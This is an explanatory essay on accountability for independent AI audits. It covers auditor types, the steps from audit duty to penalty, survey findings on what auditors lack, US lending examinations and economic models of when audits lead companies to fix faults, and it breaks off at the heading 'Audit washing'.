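# Who Audits the Auditors: Accountability for Independent AI Audits and the Consequences of Failing Them

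## What an independent AI audit is and who can be held to account

In an AI audit, an auditor evaluates an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and reports the findings. The criteria may come from a statute, a technical standard or the company's own published promises. The findings may go to the company's board, a regulator, a court or the public. Auditing has a long history in finance, health care and food safety, but it is new in AI, where outsiders did much of the early work. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed a score that US courts used to predict reoffending, and showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants.

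Some lawmakers now require AI audits. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires them for hiring software. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to make large AI developers hire an outside auditor every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California followed in September with two laws, one on outside verification of AI models and one creating a state register of AI auditors, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. These laws rest on the assumptions that outside audits change what companies do and that someone would notice a bad audit.

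### What separates an audit from other tests

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, count an assessment as an audit if it is independent, has a named target, measures that target against stated expectations, and serves accountability. They exclude abstract academic studies of fairness that are unconnected to accountability. They define independence as separation from the team that built the system, so a company's own staff can qualify if they work far enough from the engineers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, distinguish audits from evaluations and verifications. An evaluation measures some property of a model or a company. A verification confirms a specific claim, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. An audit is a systematic examination by a qualified party that gives others grounds to rely on the result.

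People often confuse audits with impact assessments, red-team exercises and benchmark tests.

In an impact assessment, normally done before a system goes live, the organisation that plans to use the system describes its purpose, the people it will affect and the risks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires this of public bodies, and of private firms that score people for credit or insurance, before they first use certain high-risk systems. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the assessed organisation usually does the work itself and that the questions are open-ended, such as who the system might hurt and whether the trade-off is worth making. An audit is narrower because it compares what a product does with what someone said it should do.

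A red-team exercise is a simulated attack in which testers try to break into the developer's systems or make a model misbehave, then list the attacks that worked. The list is useful evidence, but it does not settle whether the company met any requirement, and an empty list may only mean that the testers ran out of time. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) accordingly treats government-led red-teaming and standardised audit protocols as separate projects. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), which scores countries' policies, also marks audit mandates and red-teaming requirements separately.

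A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that yields a score. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes one type of audit, the functional audit, as an extension of benchmarking that checks whether a system still works as intended once it is in use. A score alone comes with no pass mark and no indication of who is accountable for it, and it covers only one component. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole organisation by a test of one part. For example, a model could refuse every dangerous request on a benchmark while its developer kept the model's files on a badly guarded server.

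Auditors can use all of this material as evidence, but their conclusions depend on the question they have to answer. A compliance audit checks whether a company follows a law or its own published rules. An adequacy assessment judges whether those rules and safeguards are good enough to control the risk. The difference matters most where the company writes the rules. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer (a company with revenue above $500 million that trains models with more than 10^26 computing operations) writes its own safety framework. The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which includes following that framework. A developer that followed a weak framework could pass. Brundage and colleagues borrow financial auditors' term for the resulting misunderstanding, the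 "expectations gap" between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and the smaller job that auditors do.

### Who does the auditing

An internal auditor works for the auditee, the company or public body whose system or practices are being examined. Internal auditors usually see more than external ones. But *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that they rarely share their results outside the organization and that outsiders do not regard them as independent.

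A contracted auditor is an outside firm that the auditee hires. Usually the auditee both chooses and pays the firm (the auditee-pays model), so the firm's next contract depends on the party it has just examined. Governments can screen these firms by designating or licensing them, and a firm with that status is called an independent verification organisation (IVO).

Unaffiliated auditors, such as journalists, academics and campaign groups, have no contract with the auditee. They choose their own targets and can publish what they find, but they often have to work without the company's data. Birhane and colleagues also warn that companies may retaliate.

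The term "third party" has conflicting meanings in AI auditing. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2022 field scan of 189 organisations involved in AI auditing and the source of much of the later debate, reserves the term for auditors with no contract. In that sense, ProPublica is a third party and a hired consultancy is a second party. The Illinois act requires developers to "retain a third party" and lets them pay it, provided that the fee does not depend on the result and neither side has a financial interest in the other. The Illinois third party is therefore the field scan's second party. Raji and colleagues are closer to the statute, and remark that people do not conventionally call the work of journalists and academics an audit. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an early version of California's register bill defined an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system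 "on behalf of a third party", which makes the third party the client.

| Auditor | *Who Audits the Auditors?* | Raji and colleagues | Birhane and colleagues | Illinois General Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal (employee of the auditee) | First party | First party | Internal | Does not satisfy the duty |
| Contracted (outside firm the auditee hires) | Second party | Third party | Internal | Third party |
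| Unaffiliated (no contract) | Third party | Not conventionally an audit | External | No role in the yearly audit |

Anyone who reads that a product has passed a "third-party audit" still has to find out who picked the auditor and who paid.

### From a duty to a penalty

An audit produces information, but accountability requires more. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) uses a definition from the study of government, under which an agent is accountable to a forum if the forum can demand information, discuss it with the agent and impose a sanction. In his example, Magna Carta, any four of the 25 elected barons could bring a complaint to the king, and the barons as a body could enforce the charter by arms. Kun argues that there is no accountability without a sanction, and that the sanction should lead to changes in the system. The *AI Accountability Policy Report* from the US National Telecommunications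 and Information Administration (NTIA) describes a similar chain, in which documentation and access support independent evaluation, and evaluation feeds into consequences such as liability. NTIA's *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024) likewise says that developers and users of AI must face consequences when their systems do not deserve trust.

For an audit, the chain has seven steps:

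1. **Duty.** Someone with authority obliges the auditee to submit to an audit, so that it cannot simply decline.
2. **Standard.** A text states what the system or organisation must do, precisely enough that failing is possible.
3. **Access.** The auditor can obtain the data, records, models and staff interviews that the standard makes relevant. Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in other industries and found some route to confidential material in all of them, in contrast to outside scrutiny of AI.
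4. **Finding.** The auditor reaches a truthful conclusion about whether the auditee meets the standard.
5. **Disclosure.** The finding reaches people who can act on it, such as a regulator, a court or those the system affects.
6. **Correction.** The auditee has to repair the fault by a deadline, and someone checks the repair.
7. **Penalty.** An auditee that refuses the audit, hides the result or leaves the fault in place loses something it values.

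A hypothetical benefits agency buys a tool that gives each claim a fraud score from 0 to 100, and the agency freezes payment on every claim above 80. It freezes 4 in 100 claims from honest claimants with a single employer, but 12 in 100 from honest claimants with several part-time jobs, because their income varies from month to month. State law bars any group's rate of wrongful freezes from exceeding one and a half times the rate for other claimants. It also requires a yearly audit and a repair within 90 days, with daily fines after that. An auditor examines a year of scores and fraud checks, finds a ratio of three and publishes it. The vendor then retrains the tool.

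The audit can fail if any one of these steps is missing. Without a duty, the agency never orders an audit, and its lawyers may prefer that, because an agency that has measured the gap can no longer claim it didn't know about it. Without a standard, the auditor can report 12 against 4, but the agency can reply that the tool is right 95% of the time overall, and nobody can show that this is the wrong test. Without access, the auditor runs the tool on sample claims that the vendor picked. Few of those claims come from people with several jobs, so the audit misses the fault.

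The later steps can fail just as quietly. An auditor who wants next year's contract may describe the ratio of three as "an area for monitoring", so there is no truthful finding. Without disclosure, the agency's legal department keeps the report under a confidentiality agreement, and a claimant appealing against her frozen payment does not know it exists. If the law imposes a fine for a bad result but requires no correction, the agency pays, budgets for next year's fine and keeps the tool. If the law requires a correction but sets no penalty, the agency can let the 90-day deadline pass without consequence.

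The penalty can be publicity rather than a fine. Kun treats the public announcement of the results as the sanction in one audit of a hiring-software company. An embarrassed agency might well repair its tool without a court order, but how often embarrassment is enough is an empirical question.

In the example, both the vendor that built the score and the agency that chose to freeze payments at 80 might be held to account. An audit of the vendor alone could miss the harm from the threshold. For US federal agencies, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes audit units inside each agency. Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office would back them up, because an agency's own auditors may share the blind spots of the teams they review.

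### The field scan's six recommendations

The 2022 field scan ended with six policy recommendations. Its respondents broadly supported the first four and argued more about the last two.

- **Mandatory audits against standards.** Both the owners and the operators of AI systems should have to undergo independent audits against clearly defined standards.
- **Notice to individuals.** People should learn when an algorithm is making decisions about them, as a first step towards opting out or appealing.
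- **Disclosure of findings.** Auditees should have to release the key parts of audit results for peer review, though the scan left open whether everyone should see them, as with food hygiene inspections, or only vetted people who ask, as with some airline safety audits.
- **Harm reporting.** Lawmakers should require standardised harm incident reports (reports that a deployed AI system has hurt someone or nearly did so), along with databases to hold them and a duty on companies to respond.
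- **Stakeholder involvement.** The people whom a system is most likely to harm should take a direct part in auditing it.
- **Evaluation or accreditation of auditors.** Some body should formally evaluate auditors and perhaps accredit them, without rubber-stamping weak firms or shutting out journalists and community groups.

Governments have since taken up the last idea. California's register is one version of it, and Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology considered three quality-assurance models for outside assessors in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*.

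Of the seven steps, the list directly covers the duty, the standard and disclosure. Notice, harm reports and participation help an auditor learn what to look for and help claimants use what the auditor finds. Access, correction and penalty have no recommendations of their own. The scan's researchers did see the gap in the final steps. In discussing mandatory audits, they wrote that regulators should also develop compliance mechanisms so that audits lead to real change, but they did not work out what those mechanisms would be.

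### A failed audit and a failed auditor

An auditee fails its audit when the auditor finds that it falls short of the standard. Such a finding means the system has worked, at least as far as the fourth step. It then matters whether anyone makes the auditee fix the fault.

An auditor fails when its report is wrong or misleading. Dishonesty is one cause, and an auditor paid by the organization it audits has an obvious motive for it. An honest auditor can also test the wrong thing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested commercial face-recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. Raji and colleagues recount that when researchers did measure them, they found that the software misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

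This kind of failure is harder to see because a clean report from a careless auditor looks much like one from a careful auditor. One way to detect it is a back-check, in which someone else repeats the inspection to test whether the first auditor reported truthfully. Another is a standing supervisor. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and disciplines the firms that audit US public companies. Rules can also remove some of the temptation in advance. For example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricts financial auditors from selling consulting services to the companies they audit, as *AI Security Priorities* notes.

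Audit washing is the use of a weak or misdescribed audit to claim that a system is safe or fair. The auditor may have done weak work, or the company may have overstated what a sound audit found. The face-recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy across all demographic groups, citing a test method from the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues object that the claim did not address the ethical and legal challenges over how the company had collected its face data.

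A penalty for one of these failures does not address the other. Fining the benefits agency would not stop the auditor who called a threefold gap "an area for monitoring" from selling the same report to another state's agency. Claimants' payments would also stay frozen if the only penalty were to strike the auditor off the register.

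## What auditors report: surveys and interviews

In the autumn of 2021, before New York City's audit law took effect, Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini asked people in AI auditing about their methods, their frustrations and the laws they wanted. The answers make up most of the 2022 field scan, *Who Audits the Auditors?* *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026) still cites the scan for the claim that auditors lack shared standards, tools and protections.

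### Who answered

The three researchers listed 438 people at 189 organisations with some involvement in AI auditing, including audit firms, company teams, academics, campaigners and regulators. They held ten interviews with prominent people in the field, then sent out an online survey and received 152 responses. Only 57 came from people on the list, a response rate of about 13%. The other 95 came from people who saw the link on social media or in the newsletter of the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group that Buolamwini founded.

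Only 56 of the 152 respondents had ever worked on an audit. Twelve of the 56 described themselves as internal auditors, 16 as contracted and 11 as unaffiliated, so at least 17 chose none of these labels. Ninety respondents were in the United States and 34 in Britain or the EU. Africa, Asia and South America had one auditor each.

Later studies rely on interviews, and their samples are no broader. Between April and August 2022, Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024), in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, approached 100 auditors and interviewed 34 of them, from 23 private organisations in seven countries. Six of the organisations were Spanish, partly because the researchers worked in English and Spanish. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, interviewed 35 practitioners in 27 interviews, 22 in North America and five in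 Europe, and started recruiting from their own professional contacts. Raji worked on both this study and the field scan, so agreement between them is not fully independent confirmation.

These studies all record what people say about audits, and none tracked whether an audited system treated people better afterwards.

### What respondents want from the law

Of the respondents, 95% wanted regulation to require audits, with 53% favouring a requirement limited to high-stakes systems and 42% wanting it to cover all AI systems. The field scan at one point presents the 95% as agreement among auditors, and Ojewale and colleagues cite the survey as one of 152 audit practitioners. Both descriptions are wrong, because nearly two thirds of the respondents had never worked on an audit. This makes the result more credible in one respect, since most respondents did not stand to gain the business a mandate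 would bring to auditors. A bigger concern is that respondents were recruited through an algorithmic-justice newsletter, whose readers probably favour regulation already.

Respondents also ranked 13 possible measures, placing compulsory audits first, notice to people subject to automated decisions second, and systematic harm reporting third. Most (73%) preferred several agencies, each regulating AI in its own field, to a single central regulator, and 86% said responsibility lies with both the vendor of a biased tool and the client that uses it.

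Most respondents (82%) thought the law should require auditees to disclose audit results. They split almost evenly on how much to disclose, with 42% wanting the full code, methods and outcomes and 39% wanting only the key metrics.

Respondents were also divided over whether the law should define an audit, with 47% wanting an explicit definition and 53% wanting standards and guidelines without one. Two interviewees who ran audit firms were split on the same question. Liz O'Sullivan, then head of Parity, feared that a bare requirement to be audited would attract "a whole rush of disingenuous businesses". Cathy O'Neil, head of O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), feared that lawmakers would define audits too narrowly.

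They all worried that a superficial audit could pass for a real one. Under a loose law, the vendor of the fraud score in the benefits example could hire someone to confirm only that the tool is right 95% of the time overall. If the law were tighter and listed race and sex, an auditor could test for bias on those two grounds, pass the tool and never check how it treats claimants with several part-time jobs.

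Some evidence on this comes from US lending, where anti-discrimination law is about 50 years old. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators for *The Fair Lending Model* and found some basis for both fears. Regulators never set a threshold for how much accuracy a lender should give up to get a fairer model. Modelling teams used the lack of a threshold to refuse almost any loss, and one interviewee had heard them defend a difference of 0.000001 on a standard accuracy measure. Several interviewees wanted the regulator to set one. But lenders also narrowed their work to what regulators looked at. They tested mostly for race and sex, although the law covers other characteristics. One engineer said this was because regulators seemed satisfied with it.

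Specific guidance did help in one case. Lenders were nervous about collecting data on customers' race, but without it they could not test for racial gaps. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, then published a paper indicating that lenders could estimate race from surnames and addresses, and many took this as permission to test.

One practitioner at a large technology company suggested a compromise to Ojewale and colleagues. The law would set a short, non-technical minimum, regulators would describe precise ways to meet it, and a third tier would list best practices for those who want to do more. This would set the minimum that O'Sullivan wants and still allow the broader audits that O'Neil wants. A contracted auditor would still have little reason to exceed the minimum unless the client asked.

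### Why accreditation came near the bottom

Accreditation of auditors was among the least popular of the 13 measures, and 75 respondents ranked it last. Respondents did not give reasons for their rankings, and a low rank among 13 options does not necessarily mean opposition. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini see a risk that accreditation could lead to rubber-stamping and exclude auditors without credentials.

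They recommend considering it anyway because many auditors told them that some of their peers were not rigorous. O'Neil was particularly concerned about technically able newcomers who do not notice when a client steers them towards a narrow audit. The field also had little shared method to teach them. Only 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools, and one internal audit lead said there were "literally no standards".

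The lack of standards has eased somewhat, but it is still hard to judge auditors. Schiff and colleagues heard auditors refer to dozens of regulations, draft standards and frameworks, with some convergence on the EU's AI Act and a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Yet in 2025 Verma and colleagues reported that harmonised metrics, certifications and training were still missing. For *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten experts on the evaluation of advanced AI models. Three of them said that people judge evaluators informally, by reputation and by impressions of their earlier work. That may be adequate while everyone in the field knows each other, but a city council hiring its first auditor doesn't have those contacts.

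In addition to accreditation, Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, standardize contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and impose a cooling-off period on people moving between auditing and the AI industry. These rules address auditors who have a motive to be lenient, but they would do less about O'Neil's honest newcomer, who needs training and someone to check the work.

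### Advice that the client can ignore

The field scan's most revealing results are 43 auditors' answers about what they needed but lacked. The last column of the table below matches each need to a step in the chain from duty to penalty.

| What the auditors lacked | Share of 43 auditors | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment from the auditee to fix problems within a set time | 65% (28) | Correction |
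| Power to require changes before the system goes live | 53% (23) | Correction |
| Power to require changes to engineering practices | 51% (22) | Correction |
| Reports of harm after the system went live | 42% (18) | Access |
| The system's outputs or decisions | 40% (17) | Access |
| Ability to publish an audit report | 37% (16) | Disclosure |
| Ability to write an internal audit report | 37% (16) | Disclosure |
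| Contact with people the system affects | 35% (15) | Access |
| The system's technical inputs | 35% (15) | Access |
| Contact with staff who built or run the system | 23% (10) | Access |

The three most common gaps all concern correction. Lack of access was a smaller problem overall and depended on who employed the auditor. No internal auditor reported lacking data or technical access, compared with 58% of contracted auditors and 50% of unaffiliated ones. These groups are small, so a few different answers would change the percentages a lot. The full sample of 43 auditors was not random, and even if it had been, the 65% figure would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

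Eighty percent of auditors had recommended changes to an AI system that the auditee did not make. This figure does not show how often companies ignore recommendations, because an auditor with one ignored recommendation could be counted the same as one whose recommendations were all ignored. Some of the rejected advice may also have been bad. Still, the figure is consistent with the table, which shows that most auditors could only recommend changes.

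Many auditors never reached the point of making a recommendation. They ranked companies' reluctance to be audited and cost as their biggest barriers. Three interviewees (O'Sullivan, an internal audit lead and Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute) attributed the reluctance to fear of liability for what an audit might find. A lawyer in Black and colleagues' study similarly said that lenders could increase their legal risk by testing without a legal mandate. If they are right, companies will be least likely to volunteer for an audit when they suspect a problem.

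Companies that pay for audits mostly do so because of outside pressure. In the field scan's survey, 89% of respondents agreed that companies act on ethical problems with AI only when the public pushes them. Schiff and colleagues interviewed private auditors, who named regulation most often as their clients' motive and reputation second. Much of that regulation was still to come at the time. One American auditor expected that companies "will not feel the heat for several years", and pointed to how little effort they had put into complying with the EU's data protection law.

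Auditors often could not say whether their work had changed anything. When Schiff and colleagues asked how they measured an audit's success, many had no specific measure, and some had never considered the question. Others defined success as a finished report or a smaller gap between demographic groups in the model's results. One Spanish auditor said that success begins when the client carries out the recommendations. Some clients had stopped using the audited system before anyone could check it again.

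The software and guides available to auditors are lopsided in the same way. Ojewale and colleagues collected 390 audit tools, including checklists and statements of principle. More than 180 helped to set or manage standards, and more than 110 measured how a system performs. Fewer than 15 supported campaigning for change after an audit, and two helped to communicate the results. Better campaigning tools would not by themselves make a company act. One interviewee, from a civil society group, thought that designing "the consequences and penalties that accompany these audits" deserved as much attention as designing the audits.

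### What auditors value and what they do

Most auditors agreed in principle with publishing at least some of their results or documentation. Of the 43 asked in the field scan for a link to their audit process, seven supplied documentation of any kind and four linked to actual results. Several blamed confidentiality agreements with clients. O'Neil said she could not demand disclosure because clients would not hire her if she did. The scan's main argument for a legal duty to publish is that it would remove that problem for every auditor at once.

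The scan also reports that the auditors whom respondents named as the best in the field had all published audits, which its researchers take as a sign that openness builds trust. This is weak evidence, because people can hardly admire an audit they have never seen, and two of the auditors named, Buolamwini and Raji, are among the scan's own researchers.

Participation showed a similar gap. Of 46 auditors, 19 called it critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, but only two linked to a method that documented any such involvement. Confidentiality may explain some of the missing documentation. One internal audit lead had sat through many workshops with sticky notes on the walls but had never seen the results reach a model's code or data. For harm reports, 35% of auditors either didn't use them in audits or were unfamiliar with the idea, and another 30% considered them but didn't treat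 them as critical.

Schiff and colleagues found the same habits among private auditors a few months later. Almost every audit ended in a technical report written for the client, and publication was mostly hypothetical. Few auditors spoke to members of the public. Many combined auditing with consulting and hoped for further work from the same client, and many doubted that their work was "true" auditing. Schiff and colleagues regard this as a stage that a young profession passes through. That is possible, but their interviews cover only five months of 2022 and cannot show whether the profession is changing.

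Later documents give some independent support to these accounts. Staufer and colleagues read 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025. Only three gave any detail on how the organisation chose its evaluators, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those three mostly described people hired as a human comparison group. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine a whole AI system rather than its separate parts, found that most of these audits had no external, independent auditor.

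Outside auditors who want to do more have trouble getting access. A civil society auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that companies usually give access to people who will say nice things about the technology. A journalist preferred to collect the system's outputs from outside, but US anti-hacking law meant that lawyers had to review every new collection tool. Another auditor said that companies that worry about the liability of auditing hire a contractor partly to pass that risk on. As of November 2026, independent evaluation of the most advanced models still depends on the goodwill of a few companies, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

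Confidentiality also limits what researchers can learn from surveys and interviews. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of the audits that the EU requires of large online platforms, used the published reports and noted that interviews with the auditors might be impossible because of their non-disclosure agreements. Surveys and interviews therefore probably miss the auditors with the most restrictive contracts, who may have the least power over their clients.

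### Lending, where examiners come to check

US lenders work under a different arrangement from the auditors in these surveys. Their fair lending teams are internal, and regulators' examiners inspect them routinely, even without a complaint. An examiner can direct a lender to fix a weakness and escalate to formal enforcement if it does not. Every interviewee at a regulated lender in Black and colleagues' study described a dedicated team and a required testing procedure. They attributed the work to examinations much more than to lawsuits. One bank lawyer said the bank would not run its reviews without the legal risk. An interviewee who knew the insurance industry saw no regular bias testing there.

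This evidence also comes from interviews, with 35 of the more than 100 people approached, and compliance staff have reason to stress the importance of compliance. But the interviewees come from dozens of organisations and describe procedures that someone could check, so their accounts are stronger evidence than a preference for more regulation.

Even here, the business side often makes the final decision. Under one lender's policy, an executive may decide that a fairer model is not worth the cost and accept the legal risk of keeping the old one. Two interviewees complained that firms tolerate some loss of accuracy as a model ages but refuse a similar loss to reduce a racial gap. Some lenders withhold the test results from the engineers who build the models because they fear that using data on race would itself count as discrimination. One engineer said colleagues were told to change a model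 but were not allowed to see what was wrong with it.

The arrangement has weakened since the interviews. The CFPB has removed liability for disparate impact from its main lending rule. Disparate impact occurs when a practice disadvantages a group without a good business reason, even if nobody intended it. Courts have consistently read the underlying statute as forbidding such practices, so lenders could still lose a lawsuit. But if the bank lawyer was right that lenders do this work because of examinations, some of the testing will probably stop.

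## Why an audit without penalties may change little: the theory

Lenders who test their models because an examiner will ask for the results behave as the economic theory of law enforcement predicts. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) proposed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from doing so than from other uses of their time and money. Their expected loss depends on the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment. The same reasoning gives a simple way to work out when an audit will lead to a repair.

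### When fixing a fault pays

An auditee that thinks only about money will correct a fault when

C < pF + qR

Here C is the cost of the correction, p is the chance that the authorities find and punish the fault, F is the penalty, q is the chance that the fault becomes public, and R is the business the auditee would then lose. An audit affects the decision only by raising p or q. If no penalty follows a finding and nobody publishes it, the right-hand side is zero, and even an excellent audit gives the auditee no financial reason to act.

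The chance p is the product of several other probabilities. Suppose a regulator checks one company in ten each year, its auditors find the fault in 80% of the faulty systems they check, and it acts on half of those findings. Then p is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 4%.

The vendor's fraud score in the benefits example had a threefold gap in wrongful freezes. Suppose the law applies to the vendor and retraining the tool costs $400,000. The figures below are invented and cover one year.

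| Arrangement | Chance of detection | Loss on detection | Expected loss from waiting | Vendor's cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare checks, $50,000 fine, no publication | 4% | $50,000 | $2,000 | Keep the tool |
| Yearly published audit, customers can leave | 80% | $600,000 in contracts | $480,000 | Retrain now |
| Yearly published audit, customers locked in | 80% | $100,000 in contracts | $80,000 | Keep the tool |
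| Yearly audit, $5,000 a day after a 90-day deadline | 80% | $400,000 for retraining | $320,000 | Wait, and retrain if the auditor finds the fault |
| Yearly audit, $5,000 a day from the first day of use | 80% | $2,225,000 for a year of fines and retraining | $1,780,000 | Retrain now |

If checks are rare, the fine would have to exceed $10 million before retraining saved the vendor money. More frequent checks alone would not help, because paying a $50,000 fine every year for eight years would cost the vendor no more than retraining.

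Publishing the audit works in this example only if its readers can take their money elsewhere. A vendor with competitors has to worry about losing customers, but the benefits agency does not, because claimants cannot apply to a different agency. The agency may still worry about legislators and the press.

The daily fine has an odd effect. Once an auditor has found the fault, the vendor will repair it, because 80 days of fines cost as much as retraining. But a vendor that repairs within the 90 days pays no fine at all, so it loses nothing by waiting to see whether the auditor notices. A deadline of this kind gets known faults fixed and gives companies little reason to look for unknown ones. Fines that run from the first day of use do give them a reason, at the price of punishing vendors that honestly did not know. They also still depend on detection: with the 4% chance from the first row,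 the expected loss falls to $89,000 and the vendor waits. (New York City's hiring law also counts its fines by the day.)

Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the field, give a basic formula for the size of a penalty, which they trace to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. The penalty should equal the harm divided by the chance of detection. If wrongful freezes cost claimants $1 million a year and the chance of detection is 4%, the fine should be $25 million, which would bankrupt a small vendor long before it paid in full.

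One of the better theoretical arguments for audits rests on Polinsky and Shavell's distinction between penalties for causing harm and penalties for a dangerous act, such as storing chemicals in a substandard tank, whether or not it leaks. Because most substandard tanks do not leak in a given year, a penalty for using one can be smaller than a penalty for a leak and still deter. This helps when the company could never pay for the full damage. An audit allows a regulator to penalise the company for using the tank, even if it has not leaked.

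### The auditor's own calculation

The table assumes that auditors report what they find. An auditor that cares only about money will do so if the client's future business is worth less than the chance of being caught hiding findings multiplied by the cost of being caught.

*Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation* (DeAngelo, 1981) explains why an existing client has power over its auditor. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out DeAngelo's argument step by step. The first audit of a client costs the most, because the auditor has to learn how the client works. Auditors compete for new clients by bidding below cost in the first year ("low balling") and recover the loss through later fees that exceed their costs. The auditor loses this later surplus, which economists call a quasi-rent, if the client leaves early.

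Suppose the first audit of the fraud score costs the auditor $120,000 and each repeat costs $80,000. The auditor charges $60,000 for the first year and $100,000 for each of the next three, so it loses $60,000 at the start and earns it back at $20,000 a year. If the vendor fires the auditor after the first audit for plainly reporting the threefold gap, the auditor never recovers the $60,000.

The auditor's other clients give it a reason to report truthfully. If it has nine of them, each worth the same $60,000, it would lose $540,000 if someone exposed a false report and they all left. At a 5% chance of exposure, the expected loss is $27,000, less than the $60,000 from the client it wants to keep, so the false report pays. An auditor with 39 other clients has $2.34 million at stake and an expected loss of $117,000, so telling the truth pays better. DeAngelo described these other clients as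 a "collateral bond" against cheating and concluded that larger audit firms would be more independent.

Simunic and Stein doubted parts of this. They objected that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall much after the first year, and they found the link between an auditor's size and its chance of discovering a problem very vague. The second doubt matters because DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined quality as the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor both discovers a breach and reports it. An auditor that discovers 80% of breaches and reports 60% of those has a quality of 48%. The fear of losing clients may make an auditor more likely to report the breaches it discovers, but it does little to improve its chance of discovering them.

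Some evidence from financial auditing supports the reputation side of the argument. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) examined whether audit offices go easy on their largest clients. It found that, among companies that might be in financial distress, the larger clients were more likely to receive a formal warning that they might not survive.

I would expect the bond to be weaker in AI.

*Audit Quality* (Arruñada, 2000) treats a diversified set of clients as the main private safeguard, but an auditor of the most advanced AI models has only a handful of possible clients. It can lose access as well as fees. Brundage and colleagues point out that assessors need developers' cooperation to see future models, which puts implicit pressure on them to avoid unwelcome findings. The bond also works only if other clients would leave a discredited auditor. A public company wants investors to believe its audit,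 but a vendor that buys an audit solely to satisfy a statute may prefer a firm known to be lenient.

An auditor can let a failing tool pass without lying outright. In the model of *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (2025), the auditor dislikes any gap between the client's reported figure and the one she prefers, but she also loses something by rejecting the report. She accepts any report whose gap bothers her less than a rejection would. Suppose the true ratio of wrongful freezes is 3 and the legal limit is 1.5. An auditor who tolerates an error of 0.5 lets the vendor report 2.5, and the tool still fails, but one who tolerates an error of 1.5 lets it report 1.5, and the tool passes.

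The remaining variable is the chance that someone checks the auditor. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) models an auditor's effort as the probability of catching a bad project. The auditor works harder when an overseer is more likely to verify a clean report and when the loss from exposure is larger relative to the cost of effort. If half of all projects are bad and the ratio of that loss to the cost of effort is 0.8, raising the chance of verification from 25% to 50% raises the auditor's chance of catching a bad project from 10% to 20%.

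They then compare two kinds of overseer. The first resembles peer review by other accountants: the overseer gets a private hint about whether the audit failed, then decides how hard to look. The second resembles inspection by the US audit regulator: the overseer gets no hint but commits to a level of checking before the auditor starts work. The first is better only if the hints are informative enough, and the second compares more favourably as verification becomes more expensive. AI auditing has few shared methods a peer could use to recognise a bad audit, and checking one can be costly. Both facts favour back-checks at a rate fixed in advance, though real overseers combine judgement and commitment, which the model deliberately leaves out.

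### Changing who chooses and who pays

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the audited company pay its auditor, including fee pools run by a regulator, industry levies, and payment by insurers or business customers. They don't recommend any of these yet because the evidence is limited.

With pooled fees, every vendor pays into a fund that pays the auditors. This helps less than it seems to if vendors still choose their auditors, because auditors still compete to be chosen. Having a regulator assign auditors removes that competition, but it also removes a reason to work hard, since an assigned auditor with a fixed fee earns the same for a careless audit. Assignment therefore needs back-checks alongside it. A field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat is the best-known test of such a combination.

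Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, which is why Brundage and colleagues call them natural buyers of audits. But insurers care about the losses they cover. If claimants with frozen payments rarely sue, the threefold gap costs an insurer almost nothing, and it has little reason to pay anyone to look for it. Business customers who rely on a system would also want an accurate report, but each would prefer that another customer pay for it.

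Tenure limits force the auditee to change auditors after a set number of years. An auditor in its final year has no future fees from that client to protect, so it can be frank. But each new auditor has to learn the system again. In DeAngelo's framework, shorter contracts also reduce the value of every client, including the other clients whose potential loss is supposed to deter the auditor from cheating. If all contracts are worth half as much, the temptation to cheat and the bond that deters it both halve, and an auditor in the middle of its term faces the same choice as before.

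### Audit washing

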